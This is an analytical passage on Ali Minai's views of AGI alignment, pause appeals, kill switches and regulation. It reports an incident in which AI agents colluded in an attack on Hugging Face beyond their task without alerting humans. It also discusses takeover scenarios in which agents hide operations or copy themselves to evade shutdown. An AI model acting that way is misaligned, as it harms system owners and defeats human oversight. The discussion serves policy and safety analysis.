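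Minai could answer that training had given the agents something that worked like a drive, perhaps a tendency to finish the task or to cooperate. One researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained the agents to work with others in certain cases. But the investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, so this answer would be a guess. And if any persistent tendency counts as a drive, the claim that intelligent agents need drives no longer implies that they must resemble animals.

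The agents' reasoning only partly supports the idea of the thin veneer. Many of them recognised that the attack lay outside their task, and some raised ethical doubts, but most went ahead. No agent in the records tried to alert a human. However, one agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to write to the owner of a private dataset because it considered this to be manipulation. Carlsmith's approach fares no better than the training that Minai criticises, since most of the agents failed to turn down a chance to go rogue.

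Dogs might not have behaved any better. Concern for others is one of Minai's S-attributes, and the agents had plenty of it, but they directed it at one another. To succeed, his remedy would have to produce loyalty to people in particular, and that loyalty would have to last when an agent was among hundreds of others. The agents' motives were not especially alien either. One justified carrying on with the words "task impossible, peers doing it", which is a familiar human excuse. People with a good upbringing go along with a crowd too, so making agents more human-like might not have prevented this failure.

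The attack came from inside a data centre, which was also not the setting Minai had emphasised. He expects future AGI agents to be mostly small, independent and loose in the world, and he thinks the safety debate concentrates too much on large systems in data centres, although he acknowledges what he calls the "Skynet risk" from those. Cotra (2026), giving a personal view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, fears that agents could set up a hidden operation within an AI company, bring newer models into it and gradually take over the company's work. She judged the incident to be "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

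That figure is an impression, and she doesn't derive it. She also notes that the agents weren't trying very hard to hide from people, as opposed to the scorer. But her scenario needs capable agents that cooperate on a goal their makers didn't intend, and those existed in July 2026. It doesn't require them to have bodies or an instinct for survival.

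## What he has said about pausing, regulating and controlling advanced AI

If nobody can guarantee how advanced agents will behave, one response is to stop building them, at least for a while. The Future of Life Institute has published two appeals of this kind. Minai is not known to have replied to either, but he has written about whether people can still choose not to build AGI and why AGI would be hard to regulate.

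### Two appeals for a halt

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023) called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's new GPT-4 for at least six months. If the labs didn't agree to this quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. During the pause, the labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules strict enough to make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the request did not cover AI research in general or the use of systems already on the market. The labs kept training, and Axios' *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence* (2025) describes the pause as "largely ignored".

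The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, goes further. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, with no set end date. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific consensus that the work could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for it. The institute later listed more than 134,000 signatures. In a poll of 2,000 American adults that the institute released, 64 per cent wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI development, Axios reported.

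### No known position on a pause

Minai's essays, papers and interviews contain no known statement about either appeal, and it is unclear whether he signed them. *Bounded Alignment* appeared two years after the first letter, but its main text doesn't mention the letter. The available evidence doesn't show whether he supports or opposes a pause.

On 1 August 2023, months after the first letter, Minai told a forum in Cincinnati that people would have AI as a partner for life, "whether we like it or not". Dykes (2023), in *UC hosts artificial intelligence forum featuring experts from Kroger, P&G, Microsoft, TQL*, reports the remark alongside a discussion of what programs like ChatGPT would do to education. The remark doesn't show that he opposed the letter, since someone who thinks AI is here to stay can still want developers to wait six months before training the next model.

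Doubt that a pause would work wouldn't settle the matter either, because someone could have that doubt and still sign the 2023 letter. Murray, writing for the University of California, quotes Pierre Baldi, a computer scientist at UC Irvine, who signed it on the first day although he doubted that anyone could implement a real pause.

### A choice already made, and one still open

In 2021 Minai wrote that people had already chosen to go on with AI. This describes what people have done without implying that they were right. It also doesn't mean the choice is irreversible. In 1987, for example, governments agreed to cut back chlorofluorocarbons to protect the ozone layer, after manufacturers had used them in refrigerators for decades.

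In 2023 he wrote that people need to think hard now about whether to build self-motivated, human-like robots, which suggests he thought the question was still open. His earlier remark is consistent with this if it was about AI in general rather than this particular kind of machine, but that reading is an inference.

By 2025 he was mostly asking how to build such agents. He now considered it "likely, if not certain" that agents with significant general intelligence would soon be feasible, and he recommended giving them more animal-like minds. Perhaps he had concluded that self-motivated machines were coming anyway and that someone should design them well. He doesn't say that he had changed his mind, and in the 2025 paper he doesn't discuss whether to build them at all.

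### Kill switches and forbidden traits

In *Bounded Alignment*, Minai writes that adding kill switches to AGI agents would be "both counterproductive and futile". He doesn't explain either word, but the surrounding argument suggests a reason for each. Agents at large in the world could copy their minds, so switching one off might leave its copies running. An agent that wants to survive would also have a permanent reason to distrust whoever held the switch, and Minai's best hope is for agents that behave well "by mutual consent".

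The remark is too sweeping if it applies to the agents people use today. An LLM agent on a company's servers stops when the company stops the program that keeps prompting it, unless the agent has started a copy elsewhere. An off switch that works only before an escape is still worth having because it requires few resources. People who depend on an agent may be reluctant to switch it off, which is a reason to keep a fallback ready.

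Minai's own proposals also make the dismissal harder to understand. He suggests giving agents "immutable, built-in features" that would limit or expose misalignment before it became dangerous. If engineers can build a feature that a self-modifying agent cannot remove, they can presumably build a switch with the same protection. A built-in limit has the advantage that no human has to notice the danger in time, but both devices require part of the agent to stay fixed while the rest keeps changing.

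He ends the paper with questions for AI researchers, two of which could become rules. He asks whether AGI could be restricted to a limited set of well-understood types, and which characteristics builders must explicitly avoid. Although he does not propose it, a regulator could approve a short list of types and refuse the rest, as aviation authorities do with aircraft. But Minai says AGI will not resemble aircraft, because factory tests cannot guarantee the later behaviour of an agent that goes on learning. Testing such an agent repeatedly, as airlines test pilots throughout their careers, would be a better model, though he does not propose that either.

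He doesn't name any forbidden traits, and his claim about useful agents leaves him few candidates, because if even a robot waiter needs all thirteen of his performance attributes, none of them can be forbidden. A better candidate, which he doesn't suggest, would be an agent's ability to copy its own mind. A waiter doesn't need that ability, and agents without it would be easier to count and stop. His question could therefore have a practical answer.

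### Acceptance or prohibition?

Minai concludes the paper by writing that if AGI agents become much more intelligent than people, we must either accept the risk or hope that true AGI never comes. He doesn't mention the possibility that people might decide not to build it.

A reader could take the omission as a sign that he accepts AGI. He thinks capable agents are probably close, and he describes life with them as a continuous process of learning and accommodation. His remedies are all for people who are building agents. On this view, a prohibition might even make things worse, because careful developers would obey it and careless ones would not. The first AGI would then come from people who had not taught it values in stages. The fate of the 2023 letter supports this reading only a little, since the letter was a request and companies could ignore it without breaking any law.

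One reason to read Minai as a reluctant prohibitionist is his view that people cannot fully control AGI or count on its benevolence. Someone who holds this view and hopes AGI never comes has a reason to help prevent it.

Other writers have started from similar premises and come to oppose AGI. Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence* relies on a 2022 paper by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who argued that people can neither understand how AI works nor predict what it will do. The article concludes that efforts to make AGI safe will fail. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues for preventing the development of AGI and superintelligence and building other kinds of AI instead.

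Signatories of the 2025 statement want superintelligence prohibited until scientists agree that people can develop it controllably. If Minai is right about control, scientists could never truthfully agree to this for a superintelligent agent with its own motives, so the prohibition on such agents would be permanent. It might still be lifted for a superintelligent system that only answered questions.

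Neither reading follows from what he wrote, because the choice also depends on how likely a prohibition is to hold and how much safer careful developers are than careless ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AGI has a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe if careful developers build it first and a 30 per cent chance if careless ones do. Suppose also that the careful developers get there first without a prohibition, and that the careless ones do if a prohibition fails. If the prohibition holds with probability *q*, the risk under it is 30 × (1 − *q*) per cent, which is below 10 per cent only if *q* is greater than two thirds.

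If careful developers were no safer than careless ones, any chance of success would make the prohibition worth trying, considering only the risk of catastrophe. So the better Minai's own remedy works, the weaker the case for prohibition becomes. The calculation leaves out the benefits of AGI, which count against a prohibition, and the value of delay, which counts for a temporary one. Minai's staged training is still a proposal, and a pause would give researchers time to try it, though he hasn't asked for one on those grounds.

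### What could a regulator aim at?

Whether a prohibition would hold, or any lesser rule, depends on whether inspectors can find something to inspect. Minai is pessimistic about this. He compares AGI with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and finds four differences:

1. The science behind the weapons is clear and people understand the risks, which is not true of AGI.
2. The weapons have narrow applications, which give regulators feasible targets, whereas people will apply AGI to virtually everything.
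3. The weapons do nothing until a person uses them, whereas AGI will act on its own.
4. Even an agent with fairly low levels of the performance attributes could raise its own capabilities, so the risk has no upper limit.

The comparison is fair about autonomy. Courts can usually identify a person responsible for a weapon's use, but an agent that chooses its own goals brings back the problem of accountability that Minai raised in 2015. He is less convincing about regulatory targets, because nuclear fission and dangerous microbes also have peaceful uses, such as generating electricity and making vaccines. Nuclear inspectors don't need to know every possible use, because they can track enriched uranium and plutonium, which are scarce and hard to make.

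The nearest equivalent in AI is computing power. Developers train the largest models on huge numbers of specialised chips in data centres, which are expensive and difficult to hide. The signatories of the 2023 letter asked for "oversight and tracking" of large pools of computing power, along with liability for harm and a system of audits. Rules like these would apply to developers before their agents spread. They would also cover the shift that Russell, Kahneman and colleagues (2023) warned about, in which companies were turning to generalist systems able to pursue goals on their own.

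Minai would probably answer that such rules target the wrong machines, since he expects millions of small agents. A limit based on the size of GPT-4 would miss them, and it would cover fewer capable systems each year as developers learned to do more with less computing power. An agent that started below the limit might also improve itself past it. But somebody has to make the small agents, and Minai adds that they may connect to large models in the cloud to increase their mental powers. A regulator could order the company that runs the large model to cut the connection.

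The European Union has put this approach into law. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, The Next Web, August 2026).

The law, known as the AI Act, covers these models because they are general, so the Commission can regulate them without a list of everything people might do with them. For large commercial models, this is good evidence against Minai's view that breadth is an obstacle to regulation. But it is evidence only that there is something to regulate, since the Commission's powers are four months old and have not yet been shown to make any model safer.

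The Hugging Face break-in is a harder case for the Commission. OpenAI was still testing the model behind most of the attack, so a restriction on sales would not have prevented it. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some lawyers argue the law's research exemption covers such tests entirely. An agent that had permanently left its maker's computers would be harder still. The Commission might fine the company that let it escape, but the agent would have no turnover to fine and no sales to restrict.
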